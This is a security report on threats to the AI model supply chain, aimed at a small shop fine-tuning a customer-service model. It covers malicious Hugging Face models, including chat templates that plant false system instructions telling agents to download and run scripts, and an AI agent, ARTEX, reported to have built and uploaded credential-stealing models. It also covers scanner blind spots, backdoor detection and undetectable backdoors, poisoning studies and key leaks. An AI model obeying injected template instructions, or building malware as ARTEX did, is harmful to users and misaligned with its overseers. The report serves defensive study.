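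On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all containing GGUF files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious. The five malicious repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by 28 November. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a model several times.

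Two accounts had published the five repositories. One, Mir2k, uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November, each with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. The program did nothing by itself, because software that loads GGUF files ignores those bytes. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates so that each model began every reply with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a model aimed at security specialists. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

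The Mir2k templates became harmful days after the upload. A team that inspected one on 25 November and downloaded the model again two days later would have received a different file under the same name. A hash in the team's dependency list would have exposed this change, but not the hidden program, which was in the file from the start.

Hashes also help to find copies. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 29 November that an identical file was still available from Ollama, another model distributor. The page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file by its hash without downloading the model.

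ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation of the other November case by the security company JFrog. On 24 November, a new account published what appeared to be a small Llama model. Its configuration pointed to bundled Python files that collected passwords and keys from the computer loading the model, then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

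Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the account released a second model. It had no weights and no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were the malicious models, nine were tests and two were for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no data from real victims.

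Düzgün's scan looked for particular kinds of tampering in GGUF files, so its five repositories are not a count of all malicious models on the site. Ali and Case (2026) looked for harmful behaviour instead. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, they ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. They describe only two of these as real-world malware. One gave an outsider control of the user's computer and was downloaded 108 times in three days without a warning from the site's scanners. Its weights file was about 10 kilobytes, but the model it was presented as needed roughly 300 megabytes, so even a file-size check would have raised suspicion.

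### How well scanners find hidden code

Most model-file scanners use static analysis. They find the functions that a pickle file would import and check them against a list of forbidden or permitted functions. This method is fast but crude, because the same function can be harmless in one file and harmful in another. Python's `getattr`, for instance, fetches a named part of an object. The image model YOLO11 uses it to rebuild one of its components, and all three established scanners that Qin and colleagues tested flagged the model as unsafe.

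Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to account for how a file uses each function. It simulates loading the file without running the dangerous steps, then gives a summary to a language model, which judges whether the behaviour is malicious. Ali and Case's ModelShield runs the model on a monitored machine. It records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network, and compares them with 195 attack patterns.

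The table gives both teams' results. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious ones, nearly all of which are also in the larger set.

| Scanner | Method | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Ali and Case | Missed, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 4.9% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
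| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted functions | 28.7% | 0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Fickling | Permitted functions | 99.5% | 1.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and known flaws | – | – | 36.1% | 2.4% |
| DITTO | Simulated loading and a language model | 0.7% | 0% | – | – |
| ModelShield | Monitored run | – | – | 0% | 44.0% |

The two studies report very different results for Fickling. Ali and Case count the many files it failed to read as misses. Qin and colleagues leave unreadable files out of their rates, but Fickling failed on only 12 of their 1,051 models, so this difference in counting cannot explain the different results. The teams may have used different versions or settings. In Ali and Case's comparison, Fickling found 80% of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, which also suggests that their 97.6% figure is not typical.

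How failed scans are counted matters more for ModelScan, which could not read about a fifth of Qin and colleagues' models. It wrongly passed 7 of the malicious models it could read, and the study's figures imply that it could not read another 9 malicious models. A release job that treated failed scans as passes would let through 16 of the 92 malicious models, or 17%, so a failed scan should block the release.

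ModelShield's high miss rate depends partly on what counts as malicious. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, for example printing a message to show that an attack was possible. Nine others needed either software that was missing or Windows. ModelShield found all 41 models from Hugging Face, while the four static scanners each found between 29% and 93% of them, but this comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 were models it had originally discovered.

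In a fairer test, Ali and Case ran both ModelShield and the static scanners on 10,000 models. Together, the static scanners flagged 565 models, but manual inspection confirmed only 8 as malicious. About 99% of the flags were false because malicious models are so rare on the site, even though the scanners had done fairly well on the test collections. ModelShield found 5 of the 8. A small team would struggle to investigate this many warnings, and a reviewer who sees about seventy false alarms for every malicious model may well dismiss a real warning.

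DITTO might reduce that burden, but its results come from a collection that its developers assembled. They also depend on which language model acts as the judge. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. It made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The scanners miss malicious files that call functions not on their list, are packed in ways they don't handle, or use formats they weren't designed for. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found similar gaps in the scanners built into Hugging Face. Some missed malicious files in less common formats, and one warned about a harmless feature because attackers can misuse it. The simplest remedy is to accept only safetensors files and refuse bundled code, which removes most of what the scanner would have to check.

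### Looking for backdoors in the weights

The weights of the shop's base model could contain a backdoor even if the model comes in safetensors, has no bundled Python and uses a template that the team has read. Comparing the weights with an earlier version would not help a reviewer, because ordinary training changes nearly all of the 7 billion numbers. Reading them at ten per second would take about 22 years, and no single number would look suspicious.

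Researchers have therefore looked for statistical signs of backdoors. The US research programme TrojAI settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights and works best when there are known clean and backdoored models to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models, but it needs much more computation.

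The evaluators scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, four teams achieved 1.0. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on twelve models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result fell to about 0.5, but in an earlier round on question answering, the median drop was less than 0.05.

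An unreliable backdoor is still a threat when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a phrase caused the shop's model to approve a refund 30% of the time, and each attempt was independent, an attacker would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting at least one refund approved in four attempts.

TrojAI had better results at detecting when a backdoor is active. The evaluators trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to distinguish triggered from ordinary behaviour. The median score was 0.993 when they used each model's best layer. But someone who doesn't know the trigger cannot easily produce the triggered examples needed to train a probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes scored above 0.99 without such examples, but the researchers had inserted the backdoors in those models themselves.

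The same analysis describes a newer scanner, developed at Microsoft, that searches for the trigger directly. Language models tend to memorise training examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce poisoned ones, picks out fragments that recur and tests whether these change the model's output and internal attention patterns in characteristic ways. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, though, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. The method may also miss triggers that depend on context.

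In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of backdoors, building about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Three methods that use gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They found other inputs that made the model misbehave, but those inputs would have done so even without a backdoor.

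A simpler method did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Hughes and colleagues tried each of about 24,000 candidates on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. But they had put the real trigger among the candidates. Testing 24,000 single tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 3.6 million prompts, which is feasible, but testing every ordered pair would take about 86 billion. The experiment shows that a defender can recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it.

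A search that fails to recover a backdoor's trigger can still produce useful evidence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to search for. Hughes and colleagues found that some poisoned models become unusually easy to manipulate in general, which is a reason for suspicion even if nobody recovers the trigger.

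### When detection is provably infeasible

Better scanners may close some of these gaps, but a result in cryptography limits what any scanner can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir consider a customer who pays a malicious provider to train a classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

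They prove two main results, which differ in what the customer can see. One covers any classifier, but assumes that the customer can only send it inputs and read its answers. Let h be the honest classifier. The provider delivers h′ instead:

h′(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid digital signature; otherwise h(x)

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker hides a signature in small changes to the input. Finding any input on which h and h′ disagree would require forging a signature, so the proof assumes that forgery is infeasible, as does much of internet security. The proof does not cover a customer who can examine the model's internals, where the part that checks signatures might be visible.

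The other result does cover this customer, even one who has all the weights and the training data, but only for much simpler models. One such model uses random Fourier features. Its first layer computes many values of the form

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and never change. Training sets only the final layer, which adds up the φᵢ with different weights and uses the sign of the total to choose between two categories. An honest provider draws each gᵢ from an ordinary bell-shaped distribution. The malicious provider draws them from a slightly different one, built around a secret direction s. Adding s to an input shifts every gᵢ · x by roughly a half, plus some whole number. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the total, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

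To find this backdoor, the customer would have to distinguish the two distributions without knowing s. That would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which the proof assumes is infeasible. Cryptographers have linked it to problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that they believe are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and her co-authors give a similar construction, under a different assumption, for a simple network with one layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

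If the assumptions hold, the theorem means that no efficient scanner can certify every possible model as clean. But neither result shows that someone with the weights of a modern language model could never find a backdoor in it. Those models have many trained layers, whereas the proof for customers who can see the weights covers only shallow models with a random first layer. The results also don't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. TrojAI's detectors and Microsoft's scanner found many backdoors that researchers had created by ordinary training.

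Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. The right replies to customers' complaints probably don't follow such a pattern.

### How far control of the process can help

If nobody can reliably inspect weights, it seems that teams must control how the weights are made. The random-feature example supports this, because the attack depends entirely on who chooses the random numbers. A provider who chooses them can plant the backdoor even while running the standard training procedure on the customer's own data. If the shop's five team members instead each submit a random number before seeing the others', and the training job combines the five to generate the first layer, one honest member is enough to stop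 the rest from choosing that layer. This protection doesn't depend on testing the finished model for the backdoor.

The inference has two weaknesses. First, a well-controlled process can still produce a backdoored model. If someone has poisoned the approved data, the reviewed script will train the backdoor as instructed, and the records will correctly show that nobody interfered. The team still has to recognise harmful training inputs, which is easier than recognising harm in weights but far from certain to succeed.

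The other weakness is that the shop didn't train its base model. It can check a signature on the files to confirm who published them, but it can't review the publisher's training run. Its process controls begin with the download, so it has to trust the publisher, or evidence the publisher provides, for everything earlier. Choosing a publisher with more to lose from a scandal probably reduces the risk, though an insider there could still plant a backdoor.

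For this reason the team should also limit what a backdoored model could do. For example, a cap on the refunds the model can approve without human review applies whatever the weights contain, and a colleague can read and test the few lines of code that enforce it.

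## Data poisoning through datasets and data pipelines

A cap on refunds limits the damage a badly trained model can do. The shop's team also wants to keep bad examples out of the training data. Source code management can help with this only if the repository tracks the data as well as the code.

Burke and colleagues count both deliberate changes and honest mistakes in training data as data poisoning. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* limits the term to data that someone has manipulated to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. The broader definition is reasonable for a team choosing controls, because a record of what went into training helps to trace honest mistakes as well as attacks. But honest mistakes are usually easier to find because they often show up in ordinary tests, whereas an attacker can choose examples that affect the model only when a trigger appears.

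Harmful examples can arrive in the web pages, public code or customers' messages that a team collects. Someone can also poison the data without altering the examples, by changing the scripts or settings that select, label, filter or mix them. The difference matters for repository controls because collected examples often enter without a commit, while a changed script normally needs one.

### Web datasets that change after publication

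Many image datasets are published as a list of web addresses with a caption for each, without the images, because hosting the images would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original sites, which can change after the list is published. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, for example, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.

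Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker in 2023 could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. The researchers also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Poisoning can work with far fewer than 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model gave a particular picture the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases. This attack could cost more than $60, because owning a domain doesn't let an attacker change the captions in the published list. The experiment therefore used images that already had suitable captions, from domains costing up to $1,000 in total. The researchers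 looked for real attacks of this kind in two datasets and found none.

They propose adding a hash of each image to the list as a defence. The user's download program then hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match the list. This stops the attack, but it also discards every image that a site has harmlessly resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless. Some hashes tolerate small changes to an image, but attackers can craft images that fool them.

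By the 2024 version of the study, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, had added hashes of the images, and Carlini and colleagues had added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download program. But three large datasets that came out after the study first appeared had no hashes. Two older datasets of faces had them, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. The other scripts didn't compare the hashes with the downloaded images, so the hashes gave their users no protection.

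Hashes also can't help if the recorded version was already bad. Wikipedia publishes a copy of all its English articles twice a month, and developers train language models on these copies rather than on the live site. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before they do keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed the edits well could get changes into 6.5% of the articles in a copy. Everyone who downloaded that copy would get the same poisoned text, and its hash would be correct. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia hold back each copy and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

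### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch.

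The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers trained half of them on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They trained the rest, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that learned this harmless behaviour would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

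At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 generally were not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The poisoned share is this total divided by the size of the training data. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if every model had required the same poisoned share as the smallest one.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
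|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The shop fine-tunes its model too, so if 250 of its conversations are poisoned, collecting more clean ones may not weaken the attack.

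The figure of 250 applies only to a simple behaviour, though. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

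Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, using a trigger meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every task and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt included the harmful command.

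With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, and 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. The backdoor survived all later training and had no measurable effect on general ability. Success rose with model size. With the file-path trigger, the rate was 13.1% in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one.

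But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger succeeded on only 1.4% of tasks. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, although they were shorter and the total poisoned text was similar, at about 500,000 tokens. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and such runs vary a lot. At 0.1%, one run reached 20.0%, while the average of three was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also used the same amount of data for every model, so they didn't test whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as datasets grow. Still, their results suggest that a complex behaviour needs far more poison than gibberish does, at least to work reliably.

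An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attempt to plant a comment on an ordinary web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a finished dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents (250 ÷ 0.0013), which is a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program that posts comments automatically. Placing 500,000 documents would require posting on about 385 million pages.

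### Poisoned code in public repositories

Models that write or check code learn largely from public repositories. One popular dataset, The Stack, contains three terabytes of code from 30 million GitHub repositories. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could contribute to such a dataset without breaking into anything, by publishing repositories, proposing changes to popular projects or posting examples on programmers' forums.

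The maintainers of a popular project may review every proposed change and still accept a poisoned one. The trigger in this attack is an unusual but valid way of writing ordinary code. The program works exactly as before, so its tests pass and static analysis finds no flaw. Even if the maintainers later remove the code, it remains in any dataset already copied from the repository.

Ye and colleagues tried the attack on models for five tasks, including finding defects and translating between programming languages. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, it often succeeded more than 93% of the time and reduced ordinary performance by less than 1%. However, poisoning 5% of The Stack would take 150 gigabytes of code. The result is therefore more worrying for a team that fine-tunes on a small collection than for one that trains on all of GitHub, unless a fixed number of bad examples is also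 enough to poison a code model.

*Poison with Style* (2026) reports that a code-writing model fine-tuned on poisoned data wrote code that did not adequately check its input for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, it did so for 5.8% of prompts, compared with 3.4% for the original model. A developer who tried out the model on ordinary tasks would be unlikely to notice such a small difference.

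Cleaning the training data helps only partly. Ye and colleagues found that rewriting all the code in a uniform style could remove their triggers, but they considered this impractical. Having a language model rewrite the code disrupted about 63% of the triggers, compared with more than 97% of those in older kinds of attack. Teams that use a code-writing model can also catch harmful code later, because the model's output enters their repository as a proposed change. If the shop's team used such a model to write its release job, a colleague and a static analysis tool could examine the job before anyone ran it.

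### How dataset versioning works

The shop can't review the data behind its base model or its coding assistant, but it controls the forty files of conversations it uses for fine-tuning. Dataset versioning gives these files a history like the one Git keeps for code. Each line of the shop's data list contains a file's name, the hash of its contents and the number of times the training job should use it.

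When a team member adds a file, the versioning tool computes its hash, saves the file in storage under that hash and adds a line to the list. The member then commits the list and asks a colleague to review it. Before training, the job fetches the list from the main branch, downloads the files, computes their hashes again and stops if any hash doesn't match. It records the list's commit ID alongside the model it produces.

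The hash check stops the former contractor who replaces a file in storage, unless the contractor also gets a changed list past a reviewer.

Someone could also change the mixture without touching any of the conversations. The share of file *i* in the training data is

share(*i*) = *r*ᵢ*n*ᵢ / (*r*₁*n*₁ + … + *r*₄₀*n*₄₀)

where *n* is the number of conversations in a file and *r* is how many times the job uses it. If every file holds 1,000 conversations and the job uses each once, a file of unusually generous refunds makes up 1/40 of the data, or 2.5%. Changing its *r* from 1 to 20 raises that to 20/59, or 34%. All forty hashes still match. But the pull request shows a 1 becoming a 20, and a reviewer can ask why.

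Because the storage saves each version of a file separately, the team can also restore last month's list and get exactly last month's data. Restoring the data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from the bad version, so the team must also retrain the model or return to an older one. However, if a customer asks the shop to delete a conversation, the team may have to remove it from every old version, after which the team can no longer reproduce those datasets exactly.

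The Cloud Security Alliance covers dataset version control only briefly in its AIS-12 guidance and in more detail in its data security controls. DSP-23 calls for dataset versions, approval of every modification, and a link from each dataset version to the corresponding model version and training settings. It also recommends hash checks throughout the data's life. DSP-20 adds a record of where data came from and how it changed. Teams can sign this record to make it harder to forge.

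### Data that was bad when the team recorded it

Suppose a new employee at the shop believes that customers have 60 days to return goods, when the limit is 30, and tells 250 customers so. The team later exports 40,000 conversations, including these, and records the files' hashes. Every later check will confirm that the files haven't changed, but the model will learn the wrong limit from them. Under Burke and colleagues' definition, this is data poisoning, even though nobody intended harm. Versioning would also preserve a deliberate attacker's conversations if they were in the export.

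Someone has to read the content to find such examples. If a team member reads 100 random conversations, the chance of seeing at least one of the 250 bad ones is about 47% (1 − 0.99375¹⁰⁰). With 500 conversations, it is about 96%. Reading 500 conversations takes a few days' work, so this check is realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset, but the reader must know the returns policy well enough to spot the mistake.

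The same approach fails for the text used to train a large base model. If the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset were split into 1,000-token documents, there would be 260 million of them, and about one in a million would be poisoned. Someone would have to read roughly three million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Developers must therefore rely on automatic filters, which would have to catch nearly every poisoned document to leave fewer than an attacker needs.

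Once the shop discovers the mistake, the version history shows which commit added the bad file and which models trained on it, so the team knows what to replace.

### A script that mislabels chosen examples

A change to a preprocessing script can be both model manipulation and data poisoning. Suppose the shop's script labels each conversation "good" or "poor" and the training job uses only the good ones. Someone adds a rule that labels a conversation "good" whenever an employee refunded a certain brand of headphones without asking for a receipt. The rule changes 250 of the 40,000 labels, and the model learns to give these refunds to anyone who asks.

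The person has changed code that defines the model, which is model manipulation in this report's narrower sense. The model also learns from wrong labels, which is data poisoning. The choice of remedy depends more on what the team would have to restore than on which term applies. The original conversations are intact, so the team can remove the rule and run the script again. Restoring the script would not help if the conversations themselves were bad.

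Hashes of the original files can't reveal a poisoning rule in a preprocessing script, because those files haven't changed. They also can't reveal a backdoor planted through the loss function. That attack alters examples only in memory during training, whereas a preprocessing script usually saves its results, so the team can inspect them.

Counting the labels may not be enough. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance recommends tracking the distribution of labels and investigating unusual shifts, but here 250 changes raise the share of good conversations only from 71.0% to 71.6%. An alert set to trigger at a shift of one percentage point would miss them.

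The pull request shows the new rule, but preprocessing scripts are full of exceptions for particular products and unusual cases, so a busy reviewer might accept another one. An automated job could show the reviewer how the rule affects the data by running the old and new scripts on the same forty files and listing every conversation whose label changed. A reviewer who saw 250 changes, all for refunds of the same headphones without a receipt, would have good reason to object. The comparison works best for small changes. If the pull request also rewrote the rest of the script and changed 6,000 labels, the 250 would be much harder to notice.

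The team could also record a hash of the labelled data. Anyone could then run the approved script on the original files and check that the result matches. This would expose a colleague who had edited the labels by hand or run a different script. It wouldn't expose the headphones rule once a reviewer had approved it, because the approved script would produce the same wrong labels.

Some teams have a language model do the labelling instead. A single sentence in its prompt, such as an instruction to treat quick refunds as good service, could have much the same effect as the rule. The team would need to review the prompt like code and record the exact version of the labelling model. If the model's labels varied slightly between runs, the hashes wouldn't match even without tampering, and the team would have to compare the labels one by one.

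## Model theft through repositories, credentials and insiders

A thief can copy files without adding anything to the system, unlike an attacker who poisons the shop's data, and reading a file creates no commit. Repository controls matter for theft mainly because a repository holds valuable code and sometimes a key to the storage where the team keeps its weights.

### Four kinds of model theft

People use "model theft" for several events that need different controls.

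| Event | What gets out | What the recipient gains | What repository controls can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The trained model's files | A working model to run or retrain | Keep storage keys out of the repository and review changes to storage permissions |
| Copying code and training methods | Source code, designs and internal documents | Knowledge of how to build a similar system, but no trained model | Limit and log who reads the code |
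| Distillation | The model's answers | A second model that imitates some of the first one's abilities | Almost nothing |
| Accidental publication | Whatever someone releases by mistake | Depends on the file | Check the contents of each release |

The Cloud Security Alliance's heading for this threat, "Model Theft (distillation)", mentions only distillation, the one kind of theft that repository controls barely affect. A team that relied on the heading might monitor its customers' requests closely but neglect its storage. OWASP's *LLM10* avoids this problem by listing physical theft, copying and the extraction of weights separately.

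OWASP also lists access to sensitive information in the model among the harms of theft. This may be the main harm for the shop. Anyone can download the base model, so a thief gains only the fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned weights might reveal parts of customers' conversations.

A developer cannot recall weights once they are public. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Hundreds of people already had permission to download the files, so stronger protection of Meta's own repositories would probably not have prevented the leak.

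### Distillation

To distil a model, someone sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. For a prompt *x* and a recorded answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training usually minimises

loss = −[ ln q(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln q(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + ln q(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁) ]

where q is the probability that the second model gives to each token. The shop's training script computes the same loss on its employees' replies. In distillation, another company's model takes the employees' place.

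Someone who copies a model by querying it never opens the weights file or the repository, and each request can look like ordinary use. The defences are therefore part of the running service: checking who customers are, limiting their requests and looking for accounts that act together.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. These claims come from the companies that say they were targeted. If Anthropic's figures are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, so a per-account usage limit low enough to stop the collection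 would also have annoyed ordinary customers.

### How a key in a repository gives access to weights

The shop's cloud storage lets any program with a valid key download the weights. Suppose a team member pastes the key into the configuration file to get a test working, then commits and pushes the file. The next morning she notices the mistake, deletes the line and commits again.

The key is gone from the newest version of the file, but the earlier commit's tree still lists the blob that contains it. Anyone who can read the repository can open that commit.

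The team could rewrite the history to remove the commit, but it would remain in the copies on colleagues' computers and in any forks, which are separate copies that other people make on the hosting service. If the repository is public, a stranger's program may also have collected the key within minutes.

The team therefore has to revoke the key so that the storage service stops accepting it and the copy in the history becomes useless. If the repository is private and the team trusts everyone with access, it can issue a new key first to keep the training job running. If the repository is public, the team should revoke the old key at once and let the job fail. In both cases, it should also check the storage logs for downloads since the key was first committed, because revoking the key doesn't recover weights that a thief has already copied.

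Teams often fail to revoke leaked keys. *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (Krebs, 2025) reported that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub that worked with at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone with the key could send prompts to the models, which exposed them to distillation rather than to copying of the weights.

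Some leaked keys give access to model files. The security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets from 50 leading private AI companies and found verified leaks at 65% of them, according to its *Exposure Report* (2025). One company's Hugging Face key, found in a deleted fork, gave access to about 1,000 private models.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports a much larger count of about 1.28 million credentials for AI services in public GitHub commits in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Both companies sell tools for finding secrets, so they have an interest in high numbers. GitGuardian's total is also a poor measure of how many weights are at risk, because many of these keys probably only let their holders use a model at the owner's expense. Some of the increase must reflect the growing number of programs that use AI services.

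### Secret scanning and push blocking

A secret scanner is a static analysis tool that searches for strings in the formats providers use for their keys. Many keys begin with a fixed prefix to make them easy to recognise. For passwords and other secrets without a standard format, the scanner may search for random-looking strings near words such as "password". Some scanners then check with the provider whether a key still works, which helps the team decide what to revoke first.

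Scanning after a push can only shorten the time a secret is exposed. With push blocking, the hosting service checks new commits as they arrive and refuses them if any contains a recognised secret. Deleting a key in a later commit doesn't satisfy the check, because the push still includes the earlier commit. The author has to remove the key from the commit that introduced it, so it never enters the shared history.

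Two of the four conditions often fail here. Enforcement fails if developers can override the block by giving a reason, which GitHub allows by default. Recognition depends on the scanner. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), Basak, Cox and colleagues tested nine scanners on a collection of known secrets. Gitleaks found the most, 88%, but only 46% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, a team with 100 secrets would get about 191 warnings, 103 of them false, and still miss 12 secrets. GitHub's scanner had the most reliable warnings, at 75% correct, but wasn't among the three that found the most secrets. There is good reason to favor reliable warnings in a service that blocks pushes, since each false one stops somebody's work, but more secrets will then get through.

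People also leave keys outside the repository, in chat messages, training logs and files on shared machines. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST supplement SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends continuously monitoring every development environment for plaintext secrets.

Teams can also make a leaked key less useful by having it expire quickly. The shop's release job could request a temporary key that expires after an hour instead of storing a permanent one. By contrast, the xAI key worked for at least 59 days after GitGuardian's warning.

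### NIST's recommendations for storing weights

Booth and colleagues set out three relevant tasks, all rated high priority. PS.1.1 concerns code, PS.1.2 the data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning models, and PS.1.3 weights and configuration parameters. NIST's general framework for secure software already included a narrower version of PS.1.1, but the other two tasks are new.

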